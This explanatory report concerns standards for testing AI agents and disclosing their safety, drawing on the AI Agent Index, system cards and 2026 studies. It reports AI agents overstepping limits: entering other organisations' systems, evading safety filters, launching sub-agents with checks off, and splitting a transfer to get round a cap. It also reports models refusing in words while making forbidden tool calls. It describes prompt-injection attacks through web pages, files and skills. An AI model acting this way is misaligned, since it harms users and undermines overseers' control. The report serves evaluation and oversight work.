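# Shared standards for evaluating AI agents and disclosing their safety

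## Background on AI agents, safety evaluations and standards

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software, with limited human involvement. It uses the same kind of AI model as chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Besides returning text, as a chatbot does, an agent can open web pages, run programs, edit files, send emails and spend money.

Before release, some developers run safety evaluations, which test what harm a system can do or tends to do, what harm an attacker can make it do, and how well its safeguards work. Each developer tests in its own way. The field still lacks a rigorous shared method for measuring how well different agents withstand one common attack, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), and nobody independently verifies what the companies find. Anthropic develops the Claude models, so this is an admission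 from inside the industry. Any common standard must address what an outsider, such as a customer, a regulator or a rival's engineer, would need to judge and compare the safety of two companies' agents.

### One task, from request to payment

Google's Chrome browser has a feature called auto browse, which carries out tasks on the web. Suppose a user asks it to find a hotel in Chicago for three nights in May for under $200 a night. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the Gemini model drafts a plan, which the user checks before clicking a button to start. The agent then chooses travel sites, enters the dates and reads the results.

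The model takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot click anything itself, so the software around it, called the scaffold (some developers write "harness"), does the clicking. The scaffold gives the model its instructions and a view of the current page. When the model outputs a command, such as one to press "Search", the scaffold carries it out in the browser and feeds the new page back to the model. Anthropic describes the result as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes what happened, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person.

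The scaffold's tools determine what it can do on the model's behalf. Here they include clicking, typing and, if the user agrees, signing in with stored passwords. Without tools, the model could recommend a hotel but not reserve one. Permissions limit how the tools can be used. Google confines the agent to sites relevant to the task and uses a second model, isolated from untrusted web content, to check the agent's actions.

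User approval comes last. Auto browse should stop for confirmation before it submits a form or sends a message, and it should hand the browser back to the user for payment. *The new era of browsing*, Tabriz's launch announcement for Google, illustrates this with an Expedia booking and a prompt to "Take over task". Google still lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among the mistakes the agent might make.

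The US government defines agents in much the same way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools for "discretionary actions". Discretion separates an agent from a script that fills in the same hotel form every time. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, uses a practical test. A system must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level request, and it must be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

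Google makes both the model and the agent in this example, but often different companies make them. HubSpot, a business software company, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers configure and deploy the agents. OpenAI is then the model developer, HubSpot is the agent developer, and the customer is the deployer. An outsider who wants to know whether such an agent is safe may need information from all three.

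### Five levels of autonomy

Agents differ in how much they involve the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the user's role at that level.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Full control of the work |
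| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Can edit the plan and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's knowledge and preferences | Can give feedback, pause the work and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone except when blocked or before consequential actions | Can approve, refuse or supply a password |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

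Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, and that a very capable agent can still have little of it. They take a single research request through all five levels of autonomy with the same model, tools and computer. Booking a hotel could also use the same model and tools at different levels. At Level 1, the traveller browses hotels and the agent summarises reviews when asked. At Level 5, the traveller types one sentence and the agent makes the reservation without further input.

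Real products fit the scale imperfectly. A user of auto browse mostly approves actions, which suggests Level 4, but can also take over, which is a feature of Level 2. A high level also doesn't necessarily mean high danger, since an agent that can only operate a calculator may run unsupervised and do no harm. Feng and colleagues also compare a Level 5 agent that earns money on its own with a Level 4 agent that needs one click of approval to do so, and judge the risks similar. The risk depends largely on whether the person clicking is paying attention, and Anthropic reports that users who face repeated permission requests sometimes stop paying attention to them.

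The scale has caught on to some extent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts it and requires stricter controls at higher levels. But other scales define their levels and terms differently, so two developers could both truthfully report "level 3" and mean different things. In one scale collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" is the AI, which contributes only when a human calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the consultant is the user, and the agent leads. The meaning of "full autonomy" also varies. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, and one of its scales reserves the term for systems that can perform all tasks without oversight. Staufer and colleagues, who use Feng's scale, place Perplexity's Comet browser at Levels 4 to 5,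 because the user has little chance to intervene once a task starts.

### How an agent does harm

A chatbot usually does harm through a person, for example by writing malicious code that somebody then runs. An agent can run the code itself, and Staufer and colleagues treat this directness as the main difference between the two. An agent's actions don't automatically pass through a person who might notice a mistake, so someone has to design that check into the scaffold, as Google did with its payment step.

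NIST sorts the security risks peculiar to agents into three classes. First, an attacker may feed the model hostile material. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which, for example, a hotel review contains hidden instructions to forward the user's emails and the booking agent follows them. Second, somebody may have planted a backdoor in the model, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. Third, a model that nobody has tampered with may pursue its goal by means nobody wanted, for instance by cancelling the user's existing reservation to free up budget. The third class drew the most attention in 2026, after several developers disclosed over the summer that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during testing.

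Responsibility for an AI agent's actions is unsettled. Google holds the customer responsible, including for unexpected purchases: "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task." This gives customers an obvious interest in knowing how the agent performed in tests.

### What safety evaluations test

An evaluation gives a system an input and grades the output. To evaluate an agent, testers also have to build an environment for it to act in and inspect that environment afterwards. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The test should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Grading outcomes can also be difficult. In one airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test scored this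 as a failure. Anthropic regards it as a better solution, though an airline might see it as an agent working around its rules.

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so a single trial proves little. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. Repeated attempts also help attackers. A hidden instruction that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of working at least once in 100 attempts.

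Safety evaluations fall roughly into four kinds, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes all four. A system card is a developer's published report on the testing and safeguards of a model or product. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general release and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and is more permissive.

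*Dangerous capability* evaluations test what a system could do if misused. Anthropic put a version of the model without safeguards in a simulated social media world, with account bans and rate limits, and told it to run a campaign to depress voter turnout. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with running such operations end to end with less than 10% human oversight. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the targets were simulated people and the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Tests can also understate a system's abilities if the testers give it poor tools or too little time. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a system's full abilities elicitation.

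*Behaviour* evaluations measure what a system tends to do. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, working as a coding agent, 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones, many of them borderline, and ran each ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the legitimate ones. Both figures are needed because an agent that refused everything would score perfectly on the malicious requests but be useless. Anthropic also monitored real use inside the company and found rare cases, under 0.01% of monitored outputs, in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched further agents with those checks switched off.

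*Resistance to attack* matters in prompt injection, where a third party tries to turn the agent against its user. Anthropic tested this resistance separately for coding, computer use and browsing.

*Strength of safeguards* refers to how well protections hold up against users who try to bypass them. Testers use persuasion or trickery to try to get past the filters that separate Fable from Mythos. Anthropic reports no critical failure so far but acknowledges that the filters still block some harmless work.

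The same document shows why an outsider might want more than a system card. Anthropic ran most of these evaluations in-house and chose for each test whether to examine Fable or Mythos. It states which one it used each time, but a reader who compares a rival's safeguarded product with Mythos would be comparing unlike things.

### Standards, commitments and laws

"Standard" has several meanings that people easily confuse in this debate. A measurement standard specifies how to test. NIST has a draft of one open for comment until February 2027, on evaluating "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives a person attempting a task. A performance standard specifies the result to reach. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would be of this second kind. An outside body would test an agent and certify that it operates at, say, Level 3 and no higher, and the certificate would lapse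 if the developer changed the tools or the setting.

A process standard sets out the steps an organisation should follow, whatever the results. An example is NIST's 2026 guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. A reporting standard specifies what an organisation should disclose. Staufer and colleagues sought 45 items of information for every product, and their list could serve as a first draft of a reporting standard, although they wrote it to survey the market and nobody is required to follow it.

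Meeting one kind of standard is weak evidence of meeting the others. A company can follow every step of a good process and still release an agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection. Two companies can fill in the same reporting form with numbers from tests whose results aren't comparable.

Rules also differ in how firmly they bind. A voluntary standard is a document that anyone may adopt or ignore. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, promises voluntary, industry-led standards. A commitment is a public promise by a named company. Examples include the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies began signing in 2024, and a company's own safety framework, its written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a test shows danger. The company can usually rewrite this framework. Laws such as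 California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act bind the developers they cover, whether or not those developers agree.

Voluntary standards and law can overlap. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A voluntary scale can also become law once regulators start citing it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives the engineering profession's levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for regulation.

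### The bodies involved

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its AI centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called CAISSI, in which "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the current administration's name for all AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre tests commercial systems under voluntary agreements and is also under orders to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of international standards. Other governments may therefore hesitate to treat it as neutral.

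The UK's AI Security Institute is a government research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI and tests leading models. It says its tests are not "government safety certificates", and it keeps some results private because they contain sensitive material. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that works on the safety of the most advanced models. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, sometimes as an outside tester for developers. For the Fable and Mythos system card, it examined how far the model could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment that the risk was low.

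## What developers disclose about their agents now

The AI Agent Index is the fullest account of what developers publish about their agents. University researchers first compiled it in February 2025 and rebuilt it a year later. For the second edition, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety-related information about each of 30 prominent agents. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries.

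### How the Index works

Staufer and colleagues first asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for the most significant agents, which gave them 95 candidates. They compared this list with other directories, consulted two experts on Chinese AI and kept the 30 products that met their criteria. Each product had to act with some autonomy, be publicly available, be usable without programming skills and handle general tasks rather than serve a single field such as law. It also had to be prominent in at least one way, for example by attracting 10,000 searches or having a developer worth at least $1 billion.

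These criteria favour big companies, which tend to publish more about safety, so a sample of smaller developers would probably look worse. The criteria also exclude agents that a company uses only internally or hasn't yet released. The events that several developers disclosed in summer 2026 happened during testing, so the Index doesn't cover them.

For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields in six categories, or 1,350 fields in total. Each researcher took particular fields rather than particular agents, so the same person judged, say, every product's data on outside testing. A second person reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. Eight of the fields make up the safety category:

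- guardrails against harmful actions
- sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed-off environment
- the types of risk the developer evaluated
- the developer's own safety evaluations and their results
- third-party testing
- benchmark performance
- bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws
- known incidents

The team used only public information, such as product documentation, company policies and demos, and did not test the agents. It counted evaluations of the underlying model only if the developer related them to the agent.

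On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent their draft entries to the companies and asked for corrections by 11 January, a period that included Christmas and New Year. Only 23% of the companies responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. The researchers had promised to keep the correspondence confidential, so readers can't see what the companies disputed.

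### What developers leave out

Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety evaluations for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had no documented guardrails, and four could run autonomously but had no documented way for the user to stop them. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while Moonshot AI's agent and Manus each had information in only one.

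Most of the missing information concerns safety. The researchers found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and 135 of those were safety fields. As a result, 56% of safety fields are empty, compared with about 8% of the rest.

The researchers found 21 agents with no documented default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Companies that sell agent-building platforms to businesses generally leave this disclosure to their customers. The lack of disclosure affects people who never chose to use an agent, such as a hotel clerk answering its emails, as well as website owners. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and seven publish stable identifiers that let sites recognise them. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they came from.

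The Index divides its agents into three types.

| Type of agent | Number | Example | Usual autonomy level | Empty safety fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application with tools | 12 | Google Gemini | 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agent | 5 | Perplexity Comet | 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise agent | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio | 3 to 5 once deployed | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Developers of enterprise agents, which automate office work, mostly treat safety as compliance and data security. Many advertise certifications such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and offer guardrails as optional extras. These certifications may reassure buyers about leaks, but they don't measure how often a hostile email could hijack the agent.

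Chat agents do better partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make several of them, and these companies already publish long reports on their models. The difference between browser and enterprise agents means little because there are only five browser agents, so one more filled field would raise their figure by 2.5 percentage points.

Greater autonomy has not led to more disclosure. The AI Agent Index website identifies 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", but developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them.

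Companies incorporated in the United States make 21 of the 30 agents, and Chinese companies make five. Among the Chinese companies, only Z.ai had published a safety framework or listed the compliance standards it meets. Of the other 25 agents, 14 came from developers that had published a safety framework. The difference is suggestive, but five agents is a small sample. If the 15 frameworks were distributed at random among the 30 agents, the five Chinese agents would have one or none about one time in six. Staufer and colleagues also caution that Chinese companies may follow standards without documenting it publicly.

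### Capability and safety reporting

The researchers mainly complain that developers publish far more about what their agents can do than about whether the agents are safe. Test results alone support this only modestly. Developers had published capability benchmark scores for nine agents and internal safety results for five, so neither kind of result is common. Capability benchmarks are standard tests of skills such as coding or operating a computer. Documentation as a whole supports the complaint much more strongly, because developers describe features, prices and tools in detail but leave most of the safety fields blank.

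Benchmark performance is one of the eight safety fields, although it measures capability. Up to 21 of the 135 blanks are in that field. Removing it would barely change the result, since at least 114 of the remaining 210 entries, or 54%, would still be empty.

One reason for the gap is that most agent developers build on somebody else's model. Nearly all agents outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers publish their own safety reports. In a February 2026 University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lead author Leon Staufer said that developers often "tick the AI safety box" with information about the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the agent itself. Staufer objects that an agent's behaviour also depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies, which the agent developer chooses and the model's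 report may not cover.

Staufer calls the result "a weaker form of safety washing", meaning that companies publish reassuring frameworks with little evidence behind them. The counts show that the evidence is missing, but not why. A company may be withholding bad results, or it may never have run the tests, which could be worse for its customers.

### What an empty field means

An entry in the Index can be empty for several reasons. The developer may not have tested the agent, or may have tested it and kept the results private. It may have published results somewhere the researchers didn't look, or in a language other than English or Mandarin. Or it may have published results only for the underlying model, which the Index doesn't count. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that there was none. But a customer choosing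 an agent still can't tell an untested product from one whose developer has kept its results private.

A filled field shows only that some information exists. HubSpot mentions an outside security test of its Breeze agents but gives neither the method nor the results. Claude Code has all eight fields filled, but four of the entries point to the same document, the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. The field for known incidents counts as filled because it refers to an espionage campaign in which attackers misused Claude Code to carry out hacking.

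The number of agents with their own system card depends on how strictly one counts. Staufer and colleagues mostly give four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In their discussion of ChatGPT Agent, they recognise only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and the latter doesn't appear under that name in their list of 30 agents. Claude Code is a borderline case because Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card covers a model but includes a section on malicious use of Claude Code, as well as tests of attacks on coding, computer use and browsing. A reader would learn more about the agent from that section than from a separate agent card with little detail.

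The numbers have also changed since publication. The University of Cambridge announcement listed 198 empty fields, and the revised paper, after extra checking, lists 227. Browser agents disclosed slightly less about safety than enterprise agents in the announcement, but more in the revised paper. The number of agents with known incidents or security concerns rose from five to eight. These changes don't alter the overall findings, but they suggest that small differences between categories are unreliable.

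### Comparison with the first edition

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) recorded 33 fields of information for each of 67 systems, as of the end of 2024. It found a published safety policy for 13 systems, internal safety evaluations for five and external ones for six. Developers had released code for nearly half the systems and documentation for 70%, so they were already disclosing more about their products than about safety.

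Five of the 67 systems in the first edition (7.5%) had internal safety evaluations, compared with five of 30 (17%) a year later. Disclosure was poor in both editions, and the increase is not reliable evidence of progress because the researchers changed which systems they counted. The first edition included 18 academic projects, while the second concentrated on prominent commercial products. Most of the systems with formal safety testing in the first edition came from a few large companies, so a sample weighted towards such companies would show a higher share even if no developer had changed its practice. The researchers also changed the fields they recorded, keeping only nine unaltered.

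The change of sample may also explain why the share of developers who answered the researchers' requests for corrections fell from 36% to 23%. Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of academic groups, which had responded readily.

Casper and colleagues chose not to turn their findings into scorecards, partly because developers could "game" an index by disclosing selectively or perfunctorily. Their worry applies to any standard that rewards filling in a form. A company could fill in the sandboxing field with one vague sentence without making its agent any safer.

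### Indices that score companies

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates 13 companies and their models, rather than agents, on 100 indicators that cover areas such as training data, the model itself and its use after release. The mean score fell 17 points in a year, to 41. Part of the fall may be due to new indicators and stricter versions of several old ones. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

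A high score on this index does not guarantee that a company documents each of its agents well. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, yet its watsonx Orchestrate is one of the four agents for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an autonomous run. A company's nationality is a poor guide to its score. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, but two American companies, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last with 14.

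The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026, surveyed companies, and asked seven experts to grade nine of them on matters including risk assessment, governance and current harms. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and grades for information sharing ranged from B+ to D-. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores don't certify how safely any individual model performs. They are even less useful for judging an agent that another company has built on that model.

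### System cards since the Index

The Index covers the period up to 31 December 2025, and its website still presents the 2025 edition. Some developers have published more about agents since then. A more recent Anthropic card includes the agent tests from the Opus 4.5 card and adds tests for influence campaigns run by agents and a live bug bounty for prompt injection. In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that in its agent tests the model improved most over Opus 4.8 at resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing.

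OpenAI added prompt-injection results to its GPT-5.6 system card in summer 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks rarely worked when testers delivered them directly but succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. Because agents spend much of their time reading outside content, a customer who saw only the figure for direct attacks could have badly underestimated the risk of using the model in an agent.

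Developers are also changing where they publish this information. In July 2025 OpenAI published a separate document for ChatGPT Agent, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025). In September 2026 it described "dots", its always-on agents, in an appendix to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers them (OpenAI, 2026). A survey that counted only separate agent cards would record this as a decline in disclosure, whatever the appendix contained. The GPT-6 Astra card also has a dated list of changes, including health scores corrected after OpenAI found that it had misconfigured the original test. Anyone who uses such a card to compare agents needs to note which version they read.

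These improvements come from companies that already led the Index on safety reporting. They don't supply the missing safety information for the many businesses that build agents on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and nobody has yet repeated the count for all 30 products.

Outsiders can also test agents themselves, without waiting for developers to publish. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave as agents. Its results varied widely between models and were worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tests like these can expose problems that no system card mentions, but results from the tracker's scaffold may not hold for a product that uses the same model with different tools and permissions.

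## Whether to test the model, the agent or the deployment

Testers can examine a model on its own, the agent that a company builds from it, or the agent as one organisation has set it up, with that organisation's data and permissions. A good result for one may not hold for the others, so a standard has to specify which it covers.

### The case for testing only the models

Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies that make these models have the staff to run serious safety tests, and they can retrain a model that fails. Most businesses that build on the models can do neither. The argument for testing the model is that the results of thorough tests on these three families would apply to every agent built on them.

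This assumes that the three families cover the market, that each family is a single thing to test, and that a model's safety carries over to the agents built on it.

The market claim is roughly right for prominent products outside China at the end of 2025. But nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between model providers, so a single product may run on different underlying models.

Each version in a model family needs its own test. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Claude Opus in the same coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.6 caused harm on 52.8% of the tasks they scored, and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released less than four months later, did so on 20.9%. A single certificate for "Claude" would have meant little. Testing every version would still be far less work than testing every agent.

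That leaves the claim that safety carries over, which several research groups tested in 2026.

### When a model gets tools

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then asked them for things the rules forbade. They scored each model's final text separately from its tool calls. All six models sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call anyway. GPT-5.2 did so most often. When its instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of its 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of refusals for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester who read only the text would have counted all of these refusals as safe.

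In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave each of five open-weight models 384 harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. Some of this difference may come from the wording, however, because the tool versions of the requests named particular tools.

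Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used identical wording to test models in chat and with a transfer tool. Their simulated bank capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get round the cap. Llama 3.1 never proposed breaking these rules in chat, but with the tool it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the kind of scenario. For example, it refused a $2,000 transfer in chat but made two $1,000 transfers when it had the tool. The researchers tested only two models, both fairly old.

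Some of these differences reflect how often a model uses tools. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, against 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in between 11% and 24%.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in chat can also make its tool use safer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes three combinations of model and training method in which this training reduced harmful tool calls without affecting harmless ones. After the same training, two other models stopped making tool calls for harmless requests. Testers therefore have to check whether safety in chat carries over to tool use.

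### When the scaffold changes

A model developer could close much of the gap by testing tool calls as well, but it would have to choose a scaffold for the test, and its customers may use a different one.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues wrote 212 coding tasks that each contained a trap, such as a malicious instruction in a file, and paired each with a harmless version to check that the agent could do the work. They ran 11 models on these tasks in up to five scaffolds each. An agent failed a task if it caused harm in any of four attempts. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, failed 28.4% of tasks in a simple scaffold called Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. It completed 96.2% of the harmless versions in each scaffold.

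The scaffold's instructions may explain part of this. Codex's instructions include "keep going until the query is completely resolved", and Mini-SWE-agent has no such instruction. In one Codex run, another model, Kimi K3, wrote in its reasoning that a requested change would expose customers' data. It considered pausing but concluded that its instructions left no room to ask, and the agent published the change. In another run with the same model and scaffold, the agent stopped.

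GLM-5.3 was the exception, though. For each of the other ten models, scores with the best and worst scaffolds were less than 15 percentage points apart. In Mini-SWE-agent, scores ranged from 20% to 98% across models. The choice of model usually mattered much more than the choice of scaffold, which is a good reason to test models first. Testing them with other scaffolds is still useful, because a test in Mini-SWE-agent could not have shown that GLM-5.3 would do so badly in Codex.

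*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) offers more support for model testing. Gringras scored 60,112 answers from six models, which he questioned directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds, including one with several agents, lowered safety by less than one point on average. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, but its effect varied widely between models. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras graded answers to questions, so his results are limited evidence of whether an agent will delete the wrong files.

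Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, found that changing only the scaffold could determine whether a coding agent caught an attack, and that the scaffold that worked better against one attack worked worse against another.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that training can't make a model's actions safe, because whether an action is harmful depends on what the user authorised, and the model can't read this off the text in front of it. On this view, controls outside the model must enforce the limits, and testers must judge each deployment separately. This seems too strong, since changing only the model, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, prevented many harmful actions. But outside controls do matter. When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked forbidden calls, leaks of personal data fell by 6 to 31 points. They detected no change in how often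 the models attempted such calls, so a test of the model alone would have missed the benefit.

### Three products

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it controlled most of the product's layers. It had made the model and the scaffold and ran the virtual computer on which the agent worked, so it could test them together or separately. In one test, attackers tried to make the agent fetch sensitive data and send it out, and the model resisted 67% of the time. OpenAI warned that this figure covered the model alone, without the filters, user confirmations and other safeguards around it. Those safeguards presumably gave users more protection, but the test didn't measure how much. In a separate test of confirmations, the agent asked the user before every financial transaction.

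OpenAI could also give outsiders the same range of access. It reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested everything from single responses to the finished product, and that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds of testing. But OpenAI doesn't control every tool the agent can use. Business customers can connect ChatGPT to their own tools, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry.

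Perplexity's Comet is harder to test because Perplexity controls the browser but not the websites it opens, and a website's owner can see the agent's requests but not the user's instructions. In 2025, security researchers found that a malicious page could get Comet to treat the page's text as commands. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet and no third-party testing as of the end of that year, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection.

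A useful test of Perplexity's agent Comet would need to include hostile websites. It would also need to examine how Comet treats the sites it visits, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent, while Perplexity says an AI assistant fetching pages for a user works "just like a human assistant". Whichever company is right, a standard that covered only harm to users would miss any harm to website owners.

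Customers do much of the work of building agents in HubSpot's Breeze. HubSpot's *Create and customize agents in the agent builder*, a guide from July 2026, explains how to write an agent's instructions, let it browse the web, let it change customer records and connect it to outside systems. Staufer and colleagues had described Breeze's focus on internal data as a "natural sandbox", but an agent with all these options is no longer limited to internal data. HubSpot's *Use tools in Breeze studio* explains that customers can also switch off the default review before an agent acts.

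The guide leaves testing to the customer too. It suggests checking that the output has the right format, draws on the expected data and contains no errors or gaps, but it doesn't suggest trying to attack the agent. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page lists the security frameworks that apply to each ready-made agent but gives no test results. Suppose a customer builds an agent that reads companies' websites and updates sales records, turns off the review and checks only the output's format. A hostile website could then corrupt the records, and possibly nobody has tested for this, because OpenAI never saw the agent and HubSpot never saw this configuration.

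Breeze's limits reduce the possible damage. *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security company Adversa AI, notes that the agents can't run arbitrary code or reach the host computer's files.

### When a changed agent needs new tests

Developers change agents constantly. If every change counted as making a new agent, test results would soon be out of date, but if no change counted, a company could test a harmless version and then add the dangerous parts.

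*A new model* should always trigger new tests, even when the developer expects an improvement. ChatGPT Agent was worse than one version of its predecessor, Operator, at resisting the data theft described above (67% against 75%). It also refused fewer high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers (89% against 98%). The customer may not know that the model has changed. For example, HubSpot chooses the models for Breeze, which include models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Adversa AI.

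*New instructions* are more awkward, because developers edit them often and small edits can matter. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a few sentences to GPT-5.2's instructions, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied between 16% and 73%. A short automatic test after each edit seems reasonable. Their whole experiment of more than 17,000 runs cost about $120 in model fees, so cost is a weak reason to skip such a test. Expert attackers cost much more, so developers could save them for larger changes.

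A new tool or kind of memory can create risks that earlier tests didn't cover. *HarnessSafe* (2026) reports that, of seven coding agents, Codex had the best overall safety score but the worst score on attacks through "skills", packages of instructions that an agent can load. Its overall score would therefore be poor evidence that adding skills to Codex is safe. At launch, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT Agent's memory and restricted its terminal's network access, and said it might revisit both decisions. If either restriction is lifted, the agent should be tested again, because the original results depended on that restriction.

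An agent given wider permissions should be tested again if they remove a control that the old result relied on, as when a HubSpot customer switches off the review. Results from tests without controls also don't carry over to a product that has them. Feng, Xiong and colleagues turned off approval requests and, in Codex, the built-in sandbox, so their failure rates don't describe those products with their protections on.

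*Several agents working together* can create new risks by combining their access, although Gringras's small average effect suggests they are not necessarily less safe than one agent. If one agent reads strangers' emails and passes summaries to another that can make payments, an attacker may be able to reach the money through the pair but not through either agent alone. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences with over 90% success. Testers should therefore treat agents that exchange data or instructions as one system.

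### Who should test what

One way to divide the work is to have each party test what it controls and tell the next party what it found.

| Party | What it tests | What it passes on | When it tests again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's abilities, and its behaviour in chat and with tools, in several common scaffolds | Results for each version, and known weaknesses | When it changes the model |
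| Agent developer | The whole product, including the riskiest settings that customers can choose | The models, tools and permissions its tests covered | When it changes the model, instructions, tools or default permissions |
| Deployer | Its own setup, with its own data and staff | Failures, reported back to the agent developer | When it adds a tool or data source, or removes an approval step |

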